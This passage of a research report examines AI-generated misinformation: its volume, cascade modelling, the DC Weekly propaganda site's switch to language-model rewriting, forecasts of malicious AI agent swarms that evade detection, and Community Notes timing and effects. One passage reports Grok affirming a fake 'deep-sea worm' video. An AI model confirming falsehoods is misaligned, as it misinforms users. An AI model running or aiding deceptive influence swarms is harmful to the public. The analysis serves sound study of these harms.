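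These figures don't show a clear trend. Full Fact published over 750 fact checks and related articles in 2025, or about 63 a month. 27 is more than 40% of that average, well above the "nearly a quarter" of a year later. I would not conclude that AI's share fell, because "suspected" involvement is a looser test than AI-generated content, and October 2025 may have been an unusual month. Full Fact also said it was not trying to measure the change rigorously.

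The CONVEX dataset of flagged posts on X covers a longer period. Miscaptioned media is still by far the most common type, while AI-generated media makes up 16.3% of image entries and 12.8% of video entries. Chrysidis and colleagues found that the number of AI-generated entries rose steadily and then accelerated, especially for video. The number often rose soon after a company released a new model or made one free, as when GPT-4o's image generator reached non-paying users in April 2025. Video entries jumped after the releases of Sora 2 and Veo 3.1.

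The number of edited images and videos stayed fairly level over the same period. If AI-generated entries had risen only because more people were writing notes, edited entries should have risen too. But the number of edited entries could also have stayed level if the pool of note writers grew while some people switched from photo-editing software to generative models. In that case, part of the increase in AI-generated falsehoods simply replaced edited ones. Users may also have become quicker to suspect AI after each well-publicised release.

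### Why a share of fact checks isn't a share of views

Fact-checkers choose what to investigate, and Full Fact (2026) warns that its counts don't necessarily reflect how common AI-generated content is. Suppose 1,000 false claims circulate in a month and 60 are AI-generated. Fact-checkers investigate 15 of those 60, perhaps because readers keep asking about them, and 47 of the other 940. AI-generated claims then make up 24% of fact checks but only 6% of false claims. If each got 40% more views than the other claims, which is the raw gap on X, they would get about 8% of the views.

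All of these counts could instead greatly understate the number of falsehoods written by language models, because machine-written text usually goes unrecognised.

A large number of AI-generated falsehoods also doesn't necessarily mean a large amount of harm. For Full Fact's report *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the charity and the University of Westminster assessed 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that people in Britain had seen tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged that 46 (41.1%) had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, such as unrest or financial loss. The other 66 (58.9%) had little or no such potential. The items weren't a random sample, so these percentages may not hold for AI-generated falsehoods in general.

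### What ten times as many posts would do

Because cascade sizes are heavy-tailed, extra posts increase the size of the largest cascade as well as the total. Suppose the chance that a cascade reaches at least s posts is s^(−1.2), which is a power law with an exponent of 1.2. (The exponent is only illustrative.) Among N independent cascades, the expected number that reach size s is N × s^(−1.2). The largest cascade will be roughly the size at which that number falls to one:

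largest size ≈ N^(1/1.2)

Increasing the number of original posts from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the size of the largest cascade from about 316 posts to about 2,154, a factor of 6.8, even though no falsehood becomes more infectious. The chance that at least one cascade reaches 10,000 posts rises from 1.6% to about 15%.

Real cascades may have a somewhat thinner tail. Goel and colleagues' data from 2011 and 2012 imply an exponent of about 1.4. With that exponent, ten times as many posts would make the largest cascade about five times as large.

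This calculation assumes that the new posts are independent and as likely to succeed as the old ones. Neither assumption is likely to hold if one small page posts a thousand generated pictures to the same followers. Making more pictures also doesn't give their author the huge following that most of the largest cascades depend on.

The new posts also have to compete for attention. The table shows what happens if competition shrinks every cascade by the same proportion.

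| Effect of ten times as many posts | Total spread | Average cascade | Largest cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No competition | × 10 | × 1 | × 6.8 |
| Total grows with the square root of the number of posts | × 3.2 | × 0.32 | × 2.2 |
| Total is fixed | × 1 | × 0.1 | × 0.68 |

If the total is fixed, flooding a platform with falsehoods makes even the largest cascade smaller. In practice, competition probably hurts weak posts more than strong ones, because a ranked feed keeps showing the posts that people react to. The largest cascade would then shrink less than the table suggests.

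Competition has less effect on the one-in-eight comparison because it reduces AI's effect on size as well as on volume. The extra reposts that a more striking picture attracts also depend on people's attention.

### Is there any demand for more falsehoods?

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), the best-known case against worrying about volume, argues that demand limits the consumption of misinformation more than supply does. More supply would increase consumption only if misinformation were scarce or people wanted more than they could find, and the paper reports little evidence of either. Falsehoods were already easy to make, and many went unnoticed. The average internet user saw very few, while a small group of very active users consumed most of them. Those users tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they could already find plenty that suited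 them.

They also note that conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find online in every country but more popular in more corrupt ones, which suggests that people's circumstances matter more than availability. Finally, they point out that attention is finite, so AI can't increase the number of things people look at.

The point about attention is weaker than the point about demand. Simon and colleagues stress that misinformation is rare compared with reliable content, so it could grow without displacing much else. If false news takes up 2% of what people see, doubling it would reduce everything else only from 98% to 96%. Finite attention would tightly limit false news only if false stories competed mainly with one another. Otherwise, only a lack of demand would stop the increase.

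Evidence from the 2024 elections mostly supports them. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, July 2025) concluded that the large predicted effects did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. The continuing lead of miscaptioned media also fits their argument that people who wanted to deceive others already had cheap ways to do it.

Their claim that AI has "very little room to operate" on the supply side has held up less well. The counts from Full Fact and X both rose sharply in 2025, and AI-generated media remained over-represented among viral posts in most months. If demand had already been satisfied, we might expect people to ignore most of the extra fakes. The argument about demand could still be right, though, because the virality scores compare AI-generated posts only with other flagged posts from the same month. AI-generated fakes could be taking their audience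 from miscaptioned photographs while the total audience for false news stays the same.

To settle the dispute, researchers need to know whether false news is taking a growing share of all views. Science Feedback's European samples, which weight posts by views, could show this if the organisation repeats them for several years. A rising share wouldn't prove that AI was the cause, but a steady share during a large increase in AI-generated posts would be strong evidence for Simon and colleagues' view.

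Some of the new falsehoods don't look like the partisan material their argument describes. Full Fact investigated Facebook pages that posted large numbers of invented stories about British politicians, with AI-generated pictures. The investigation led Meta to remove some of the most prolific accounts. The stories were heartwarming, and some readers believed them, including a commenter who thought a politician's kindness to animals would win votes. Few people were probably searching for such stories, but some enjoyed seeing them in their feeds. It isn't clear whether those readers would otherwise have read other false stories or none.

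Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies. The effect of volume could be larger or smaller elsewhere. In *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*, Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026) studied Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey, and found that political elites' use of AI for propaganda varied among them.

In Africa, the size of the online audience can understate how far a falsehood spreads. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. That limits how many people an online falsehood can reach directly. But the people who are online include many journalists, politicians and religious leaders, who may repeat it on the radio or in person. Counts of views and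 reposts would leave out the people who hear it that way, and an online correction would not reach them.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

Professional propagandists evidently find generative AI useful. NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) describes the company Graphika's analysis of nine influence operations, some linked to China or Russia. All nine had increasingly adopted generative AI, though they often used it badly. An investigator quoted in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) said lower costs were allowing many more firms to sell such services.

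The best measurements come from a single website. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (*Generative propaganda*, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. They collected 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, its operators copied articles from other sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and changed little except the name of the source. After that date, they used a language model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the switch because the text stopped matching its sources word for word and some articles contained notes generated by the model. One note said the article took a cynical tone towards NATO and American politicians, as instructed.

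After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. This is a cautious estimate, because Wack and colleagues used a busier earlier period as the baseline rather than the two months just before the switch, when output had fallen. Saving effort on writing can't fully explain the increase, because copying an article takes even less work than having a model rewrite it. AI may have helped more with choosing articles. Leaked notes show that the model scored stories for importance, and rewriting allowed the operators to use mainstream sources that lacked the slant they wanted. Wack and colleagues also can't rule out that the operators decided to invest more in the site at the same time.

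The researchers also report that the site covered a wider range of topics, based on a measure called entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an article that a topic model assigns to topic i. An article about one topic scores 0, and one that mixes several scores higher. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but it only measures how much individual articles mix topics. A site that published half its articles only about crime and half only about football would score 0. The change in sources is better evidence that the site broadened its coverage.

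The site's articles did not seem to get worse after it switched to AI. A survey experiment with 880 American adults used ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets persuaded readers, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible either way. They were also no less willing to share the AI-written articles. Since people had written the earlier articles, this suggests that a 2023 model could already match ordinary human propaganda, at least on one subject.

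Wack and colleagues measured output and persuasion, but not how many people read the site. Most of the articles were probably there to make the site look like a real newspaper. Its operators used that appearance to launder just over a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false story that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts.

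Counting articles could therefore give the wrong idea of what AI contributed. Thousands of rewritten news stories that nobody shares add almost nothing to the spread of false news. But if they make a site look trustworthy enough for a member of Congress to repeat one of its made-up stories, they may help produce a very large cascade. In that case, AI makes a few false stories spread further by surrounding them with many rewritten ones.

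### Finding an audience

Simon and colleagues argue that the difficulty of reaching people limits misinformation more than the difficulty of making it. For example, 1,000 accounts with 20 human followers each can directly reach at most 20,000 people. By comparison, the accounts that posted flagged AI-generated falsehoods on X averaged 596,000 followers.

Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people trying to influence the 2016 US election. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the team published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, through 470 pages, accounts and groups, and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. On Twitter, however, 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, according to research cited in *How malicious AI swarms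 can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025). A language model could easily have multiplied the agency's output, but showing more items to the same 1% would not have widened its reach.

Accounts run by language models could help false news spread if they attracted their own followers. They might do this better than older bots, which mostly repeated fixed messages, because they can hold conversations. An experiment with human participants, reported in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), suggests that this is possible. Each person in the treatment group was given a personalised bot within a small social network. People followed the bots at high rates and also sought out other people whose views were close to the bot's. These bots promoted accurate beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show that a bot promoting false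 ones would do as well. It does show that a language model can change whom people listen to, which a single false post rarely does.

### What researchers have measured

There is very little data on language-model accounts that spread falsehoods on real platforms. *Appeal and Scope of Misinformation Spread by AI Agents and Humans* (Ng, Zhou and Carley, 2025) uses "AI agents" to mean bots from around the time the COVID-19 vaccines launched, before ChatGPT existed. The paper analysed 5.8 million tweets containing misinformation about the vaccines. Tweets by humans tended to have greater "appeal", meaning popularity, and greater "scope", meaning potential reach, than tweets by bots.

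The result therefore doesn't show whether language-model accounts would do better or worse than people. It also compares individual tweets, so bots could still have a large effect through volume. If a bot's average tweet reached a quarter as many people as a human's, a bot that posted ten times as often would still reach more people in total, as long as its tweets reached different people. The studies of earlier bots found a similar pattern.

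*Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) describes bots powered by language models as still rare on Twitter. Researchers can sometimes identify these bots because they mistakenly post phrases such as "as an AI language model." This method catches only careless operators, as the leaked notes did at DC Weekly. A competent operator would filter out such phrases with a few lines of code, so the number of accounts researchers have caught is a minimum.

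### What comes from simulations

Because real accounts are hard to study, many researchers simulate social networks in which language models play the users. Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, tested networks of more than 100 simulated users. A rumour reached anywhere from nobody to 83% of them, depending on the network, the users' personalities and the rules for passing on rumours. The range mostly shows how much the outcome depends on the researchers' choices, so it would be a mistake to quote the 83% as a forecast.

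Another simulation, *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025), measured distortion instead of reach as 21 simulated personas passed along news on ten subjects. On average, every persona altered the news enough for the researchers to class the result as a lie, and eight altered it enough to count as propaganda. For a crime story, 16 of the 21 altered it that much. This may be useful evidence about chains of AI systems that rewrite one another's text, but it is poor evidence about human users, who usually repost messages unchanged.

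Simulated users probably also differ from people in why they share falsehoods. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) compares the two and finds that simulations give too much weight to attitudes and too little to social connections. Simulations with this flaw are especially unsuitable for studying cascades, which depend on who is connected to whom.

### The warnings about swarms

The most serious warnings concern groups of AI agents that work together. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a group of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight, and can operate across several platforms.

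Such a swarm could increase both the number of cascades and their size. Its agents could like one another's posts so that a ranked feed shows them to more people. They could also test many versions of a claim and promote whichever did best. In the simple branching model, switching from a version with an R of 0.8 to one with an R of 0.9 doubles the average cascade from five posts to ten. Volume could in this way lead to larger cascades, even if the typical AI-generated post is no more infectious than any other.

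Agents could also make a false claim seem more popular than it is. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that earlier campaigns often posted one message word for word from many accounts, because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen repeatedly. A model can reword the message for each account, so the posts look like many people's independent opinions. The repetition can work even if none of the posts spreads widely, so studies that compare the size of individual cascades would miss this effect.

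For now, these are forecasts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call the harms they describe conditional, and say platform design and growing public scepticism could reduce them. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote that there was "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect to see mixed operations first, with people providing strategy, local knowledge and credible accounts, and models translating and producing many variations. Small models on ordinary computers can already cut the time and cost of writing short political posts in the voice of an invented person, but nobody has tested them in a real coordinated campaign.

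The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because detection methods usually look for accounts that behave too much alike, and a good swarm would vary its wording and posting times. But a swarm that carefully avoids detection may also struggle to attract much attention. The forecasts mostly depend on agents being able to blend in and gain influence at the same time, which is harder than doing either alone.

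Swarms would also make reach harder to measure. If 1,000 automated accounts reposted a falsehood that no human ever saw, the cascade would have 1,001 posts, enough to put it in roughly the top one in 100,000 in Goel and colleagues' data. Researchers who ranked posts by likes, reposts and replies would count it as a success. View counts could also mislead if they included visits by automated accounts. To measure how many people a swarm had reached, researchers would need the platform to identify automated accounts and separate their views from those of humans.

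## How long is the window for correcting a false post, and is it shrinking?

A false post on X typically gets half of its reposts in about six hours. A correction usually takes 15 to 18 hours to appear, if one appears at all. AI could widen this gap by making reposts happen sooner or corrections take longer, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it has done either.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) provide the most widely used baseline in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*. They studied 237,677 English-language X posts from October 2022 to June 2024 on which users had written notes, and counted each post's reposts minute by minute for its first 36 hours. The average half-life over those 36 hours was 6.25 hours for posts on which X eventually displayed a note and 5.75 hours for the rest. Displayed notes took a median of 18.1 hours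 to appear, and the mean was 61.4 hours because some took many days. Only 13.5% appeared within 5.75 hours, and the fastest took about an hour and a quarter.

These delays describe only the posts that got a displayed note, about 15% of the total. If 13.5% of those had the note before they reached their half-life, only about 2% of all the posts did. Some of the posts without a displayed note were probably accurate and didn't need one.

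The amount of spread left when a note appears depends on the ratio of the response time to the half-life. As a rough model, suppose the number of reposts still to come halves every h hours. After t hours, the share still to come is:

share left = 2^(−t/h)

If a post has a half-life of 6.25 hours, a note that appears after 18.1 hours can affect at most 13% of its reposts. Halving the half-life or doubling the response time would cut that share to about 2%. Real posts don't fade this regularly, but the model shows why half-life and response time matter equally.

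### Views may run out sooner

The window for preventing views could be much shorter than the window for preventing reposts. In January 2023, soon after Twitter made view counts public, *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) recorded the views of about 5,000 tweets repeatedly over 11 hours and again after 24 hours. The median tweet received half of its one-day views within 80 minutes. In a larger sample, views per second peaked an average of 72 seconds after posting.

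The 80 minutes was measured on ordinary tweets, so it shouldn't be applied to viral falsehoods. In the larger sample, the median tweet had seven views after half an hour, whereas flagged posts on X often have millions. A post that people keep reposting gains new viewers for longer than an ordinary tweet, which stops spreading after it reaches some of its author's followers. About one tweet in 18 gained more than 50% extra views between its first and third days. To find the half-life of views for false posts, researchers would need to record their views in the same way.

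### Writing a note and rating it

A note's response time has two parts, writing and rating. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, examined notes from January 2023 to May 2025. Posts that received a helpful note got their first one after a median of 15.3 hours. Notes rated helpful earned that rating a median of 6.2 hours after they were written. More than half of the typical delay therefore seems to come before the note is written.

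Health posts show a similar split. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 30,791 English-language notes on health posts up to August 2025. The median time was 10.4 hours from post to first note and another 7.2 hours from note to verdict. The paper adds these to get a median total of 17.6 hours, but adding two medians doesn't generally give the median total. For the slowest tenth, the first note took more than 49 hours and the verdict more than 76 hours after that.

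Raters reached no verdict on 87.9% of the health notes, and X doesn't display a note without one. Notes with a verdict aren't always displayed either, because raters can decide that a note is unhelpful.

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues also found that the longer a contributor took to write a note, the longer it took to be rated helpful and the less likely that was to happen. Late writing seems to delay rating, plausibly because fewer contributors still come across an old post and rate its notes. But the claims that are easiest to refute may also attract the earliest notes, in which case writing the same note sooner would help less than the correlation suggests.

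Professional fact-checkers may not be any faster. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite research in which fact-checkers took up to four days on average, and describe the 65.7-hour average delay for helpful notes as comparable. But a few very late notes greatly raise that average, and half of the posts with a helpful note had one within 15.3 hours.

### Comments that come before notes

Ordinary users often object to a false post long before anyone writes a Community Note. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 2.2 million comments on 1,841 posts with notes, looking for comments that disputed the post and gave a reason or evidence. The first such comment appeared after a median of six minutes, compared with 9.7 hours for the first note. On 99.4% of the posts, a correcting comment came before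 any note.

The six-minute figure probably overstates how quickly useful corrections appear. The researchers counted any comment that tried to correct the post, even if the comment was wrong. These posts also had about 1,200 comments each, so even a few classification errors could make the first correction seem very early.

A comparison group of posts without notes shows how large this problem could be. The model labelled only 1.5% of the comments on these posts as corrections, but if all of those labels were mistakes, a post would have a better than three in four chance of getting at least one false label in its first 100 comments. Within two hours, 79% of the posts without notes had at least one comment labelled as a correction, so such a label is weak evidence that a post is false.

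The number of correcting comments is more informative. By 9.7 hours, the median post with a displayed note had 15.5 of them, while the median post without notes had four. Comments that linked to fact-checking sites came much later than the rest, and only about half appeared before the first note. People can say within minutes that something looks wrong, but they often need hours to find published evidence. Only people who open the replies see a correcting comment.

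### Notes on AI-generated posts

The CONVEX data on flagged images and videos allow a direct comparison between AI-generated and miscaptioned posts. Chrysidis and colleagues report the following figures. The time to the first note is a median, and the numbers of notes are averages.

| | AI-generated video | Miscaptioned video | AI-generated images | Miscaptioned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to first note | 11.30 | 9.06 | 11.69 | 9.41 |
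| Posts with a verdict on at least one note | 36.2% | 29.5% | 30.5% | 28.4% |
| Notes needed for first verdict | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| Notes per post | 1.61 | 1.85 | 1.78 | 1.89 |

According to the paper's abstract, AI-generated content reaches consensus "more quickly once flagged". But the evidence is the number of notes needed before a verdict, not the number of hours. Suppose one post's only note gets a verdict after 30 hours, while another post gets three notes in its first hour and the third gets a verdict an hour later. By this measure, the first post is quicker because it needed only one note.

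AI-generated posts may also score lower on this measure because they attract fewer notes. Chrysidis and colleagues don't report how many hours raters took. If the rating stage normally takes about six hours, raters would have to finish in about four for a note on an AI-generated video to appear as early as one on a miscaptioned video.

In the simple model, with a half-life of 6.25 hours, a 2.24-hour delay leaves a note on an AI-generated video with 22% fewer reposts to affect. But AI-generated videos are also 23% more likely to get a verdict, which would almost offset the delay if the rating stage takes as long for them as for other videos. For images, the delay is about the same but a verdict is only 7% more likely, so notes on AI-generated images would have about 17% less spread to affect. Raters are also more likely to find notes on AI-generated posts helpful, especially for video, which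 would improve both results a little.

The delay may have little to do with AI. The figures pool several years of notes, and AI-generated posts are concentrated in the later years. If first notes became slower for every kind of post during that time, AI-generated posts would appear to wait longer for a note because they are more recent. Comparing AI-generated posts with other posts month by month would show whether the gap is real and whether it is growing.

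### Have half-lives or delays changed?

The shorter half-lives in recent studies do not show that the same kind of content now fades faster than it used to, because the studies measured different things. *Characterizing the Life Cycle of Online News Stories Using Social Media Reactions* (2013) found that visits to two classes of news article had average half-lives of 20 hours and 8 hours, and noted that an earlier study of visits had found 36 hours. Ten years later, Pfeffer and colleagues found a half-life of 80 minutes for views of tweets, most of which hardly anyone saw. Chuai and colleagues found a half-life of about six hours for reposts of posts that had attracted notes.

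The response times are more alike, but they don't form a trend either.

| Source | Notes or posts covered | Median hours from post to first note | Median hours from note to verdict | Median hours from post to helpful note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuai and colleagues | English posts, October 2022 to June 2024 | – | – | 18.1 |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Notes from January 2023 to May 2025 | – | 6.2 (helpful only) | 15.3 |
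| Wu and colleagues | English health notes up to August 2025 | 10.4 | 7.2 | – |

The fall from 18.1 to 15.3 hours may not mean that notes became faster, because the two periods overlap for well over a year and the studies selected their notes differently.

*Better with Experience* (2026) reports more recent medians for health notes of 6.1 to 7.1 hours to the first note, depending on the type of post, and 6.4 to 7.3 hours from the note to a verdict. The improvement looks larger here, but these medians cover only notes that got a verdict. Late notes are less likely to get a helpful verdict, so leaving out the undecided notes probably removes many of the slowest. The share of health notes without a verdict hardly changed, at about 87%.

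None of these studies measures half-lives or note delays in the same way year after year, and none shows that AI is shrinking the correction window. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, November 2026) still cites the 18.1 hours and 6.25 hours that Chuai and colleagues found in data ending in June 2024. Those figures largely predate the sharp rise in AI-generated posts in 2025, so the window may have lengthened or shortened since then.

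Researchers could find out fairly easily whether the window is shrinking. X publishes when contributors write notes and when raters reach verdicts, and Chuai and colleagues retrieved minute-by-minute repost counts for posts many months old. Anyone with the same access could calculate both numbers for every quarter since 2022. To separate the effect of AI from changes to X's feed or its pool of contributors, they would also need to compare AI-generated and miscaptioned posts within each quarter.

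### AI that writes corrections

AI is also changing how false posts are corrected. In September 2025, X began letting AI systems propose Community Notes, which human contributors still rate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that helpful notes per day had risen by 86% a year later. In June 2026, the company's own AI writer produced 52% of all helpful notes. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time.

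The AI writer tested in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), however, tended to submit its notes late. Raters found 13% of its notes helpful, compared with 18% of human notes. Submitting late may explain part of the gap, because it left less time to collect ratings.

AI writers can't start as soon as a post appears, because X sends them a post only after users have questioned it, such as by requesting a note or asking the chatbot Grok whether it is true. The broadest of X's four feeds includes posts that only one user has questioned. The median post in that feed was about three hours old when it arrived, though a tenth arrived within nine minutes of being posted. In the narrowest feed, which requires the most requests, the median post was ten hours old. In the simple model, a post has had about 29% of its reposts after three hours and 67% after ten.

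Even if a model wrote a perfect note as soon as a post appeared, people would still have to rate it. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that rating takes a median of 6.2 hours, which is almost exactly one half-life. Rating would probably be somewhat faster for such a note, because notes written early tend to get their verdicts sooner. But faster writing alone can't bring the typical response time down to minutes.

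More notes could even slow down ratings if the number of raters doesn't grow as well. Arora and colleagues argue that AI writers shift the main bottleneck from writing notes to evaluating them. Ratings are already scarce. According to Miller and colleagues, a note effectively needs at least ten ratings before it can count as helpful, and 54% of notes without a verdict have fewer.

To limit this problem, X's AI writer deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest that they will fail. In June 2026 its notes took up only 22% of all ratings, although they made up 41% of all notes. "Collaborative" notes, which X introduced in February 2026, have been less efficient. A model drafts these notes and then revises them in response to contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that they took longer to reach a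 verdict than other notes. Only 1.8% were judged helpful, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people. The median collaborative note attracted just five raters across all its versions.

AI has therefore clearly increased the number of corrections, but its effect on their speed is uncertain. Miller and colleagues argue that their writer's head start means notes are displayed earlier, which seems likely for the posts it covers. But they don't report the median time between a post's publication and a note's display, which is needed to compare 2026 with the earlier baseline.

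The response time can also fall to zero if someone has already corrected the same claim elsewhere. Arora and colleagues took claims from X posts that had received helpful notes and searched for them on Bluesky, another platform. They found 916 matching posts, 48% of which appeared after raters on X had found a note on the claim helpful. Bluesky could have corrected those later posts immediately by reusing the notes. The study left out claims that depended on an image or video, including most AI-generated fakes. However, X already reuses some notes on posts that contain the same picture or video.

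### A day, twenty days and a few minutes

Response times vary from case to case, even for one fact-checking organisation. On 26 August 2026, the day of severe floods in Nepal, an X account posted a video of water destroying a village street. The American fact-checking site Lead Stories published a correction the next day, *FAKE Video Claiming To Show Nepal Flooding Is AI-Generated* (2026), which points out oversized motorcycles and a building that appears from nowhere. The site also checked a false claim about the floods that did not require AI. People had presented a real video of an elephant rescuing a man as footage of the floods, but it came from India weeks earlier.

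The other video took much longer to correct. On 3 November 2026, an X account posted a clip of a giant worm rising from the sea behind a cruise ship. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Giant Sea Worm Emerging Behind Cruise Ship Is AI-Generated* (2026) appeared 20 days later. The delay is more likely due to low urgency than to difficulty. A sea monster is less urgent to correct than a false video of a real disaster, and this one was unlikely to be hard to debunk because it closely resembled a sandworm from the film *Dune*.

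The user who wrote the post had asked Grok what the creature was, and Grok replied the same day that it was a "colossal deep-sea worm (or leviathan)". The reply may have been part of a joke, but it did not correct the falsehood, and a reader who took it seriously would have been worse informed than before.

At a half-life of 6.25 hours, a post has about 7% of its reposts still to come after one day and practically none after 20 days. Late checks can still help if the story returns, or if somebody cites them in a note on another copy. These two examples can't show whether fact-checkers are becoming slower. Each delay is measured from a single post, which may not have been the video's first appearance, and the two cases were chosen for their contrast, so they can't be used to estimate the average.

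For some falsehoods, the half-life of reposts hardly matters because the harm comes from the first people to see them. On 22 May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably AI-generated, spread on Twitter. US share prices dipped within minutes and recovered after officials said there had been no explosion. The fastest note in Chuai and colleagues' data took an hour and a quarter, which would have been too late to prevent the dip.

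But windows this short existed before generative AI. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. The message had no picture, but the Dow Jones index still fell about 1% within minutes before recovering.

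## How much spread does a correction prevent, and how much depends on its timing?

A Community Note cuts a false post's later reposts by roughly half, but most notes appear so late that they prevent only 10% to 20% of a post's total reposts. Two large studies reached broadly similar answers with different methods. Both had to estimate how far each corrected post would have spread without its note.

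Comparing reposts before and after a note would overstate the note's effect, because reposting slows over time even without a note. Comparing corrected posts with all uncorrected ones would also be misleading, because corrected posts tend to be more popular.

### A stand-in for each corrected post

Slaughter and colleagues used synthetic controls to deal with this. For each of 6,757 posts on which X displayed a note in spring 2023, they built a stand-in, which was a weighted average of posts on which users had proposed notes but X had displayed none. They chose the weights so that the stand-in's views, reposts, likes, replies and cascade shape closely matched those of the real post for up to 12 hours before the note appeared. They then used what happened to the stand-in after that point to estimate what would have happened to the real post without a note.

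For example, suppose a post has 1,000 reposts when its note appears, and its stand-in also has 1,000. If the stand-in ends with 1,300 and the real post with 1,150, the note has halved the later reposts, from 300 to 150, but reduced the total by only 12%. The actual results for reposts are very close to this. The averages below are for two days after the note appeared.

| Average per post | Without a note (estimated) | With a note | Cut in later growth | Cut in total |
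|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 2,234 | 1,975 | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 16,089 | 13,955 | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 2,270 | 2,112 | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 2.89 million | 2.73 million | 13.5% | 5.5% |

To check their method, the researchers pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did. They correctly found no effect in that hour.

### Comparing changes instead of totals

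Chuai and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change. They paired each corrected post with an uncorrected one that had a similar author and content, and gave the uncorrected post a pretend note at the same age. In simplified form, their estimate is:

effect = (after ÷ before, corrected posts) ÷ (after ÷ before, matched posts) − 1

Suppose reposts per hour fall from 100 to 30 on corrected posts and from 80 to 60 on the posts they are paired with. The rates fall to 30% and 75% of their earlier levels, so the effect is 0.30/0.75 − 1, a cut of 60%. The actual estimate was a cut of 62.0% from one to 12 hours after the note. In the journal version, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026), the estimate is 61.2%.

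The preprint estimates that notes prevented 15.3% of reposts in a post's first 36 hours. It also reports that the average corrected post had 1,793 reposts and would have had 2,239 without a note, a 20% reduction. The 15.3% is probably an average of each post's percentage reduction, which gives posts with few reposts as much weight as posts with many. The 20% is the better figure to compare with the 11.6% that Slaughter and colleagues found.

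The studies' results differ partly because they cover different periods. Chuai and colleagues' estimate of the reduction in later reposts rose from about 25% in the programme's first month to about 70% after 21 months. For March to June 2023, the months that Slaughter and colleagues covered, it was 46% to 55%.

Difference-in-differences works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without notes. Chuai and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the hours before notes appeared, which supports that assumption. Synthetic controls don't need it, but they assume that posts that spread similarly before the note would have continued to do so without it. Both methods would overstate the effect if other corrections arrived at about the same time as the note. For example, a news report that debunks a claim could discourage sharing and give somebody the evidence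 to write a note.

Notes also prompt some authors to delete their posts, which stops those posts from spreading further. Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below the threshold for display, and found that displaying a note roughly doubled the odds of deletion. A separate study, described by the University of Rochester, found a smaller effect, with authors 32% more likely to delete posts with public notes than posts whose notes stayed private.

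### Who still sees the post

The view counts show how much of a false post's audience a note misses. According to Slaughter and colleagues' estimates, the average post would have had 2.89 million views without a note. These divide roughly as follows:

- 1.71 million (59%) came before the note appeared.
- 1.02 million (35%) came afterwards, with the note under the post.
- 0.16 million (6%) never happened because of the note.

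For every view the note prevented, about six views therefore came with a correction. Not everyone who saw the post would have read the note, but counting only prevented views leaves out most of what notes do.

By the same arithmetic, 41% of views but only 25% of reposts were still to come when the note appeared. The 80-minute half-life of views on ordinary tweets would suggest the opposite. For flagged posts, there seems to be more time to correct viewers than to prevent reposts, probably because X's feed keeps showing a popular post after people have mostly stopped sharing it. However, a few enormous posts strongly influence these averages.

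This also helps explain why views fell so much less than reposts. The average post had about 1,300 views for every repost, but each prevented repost was associated with only about 620 fewer views.

### Small changes in sharing add up

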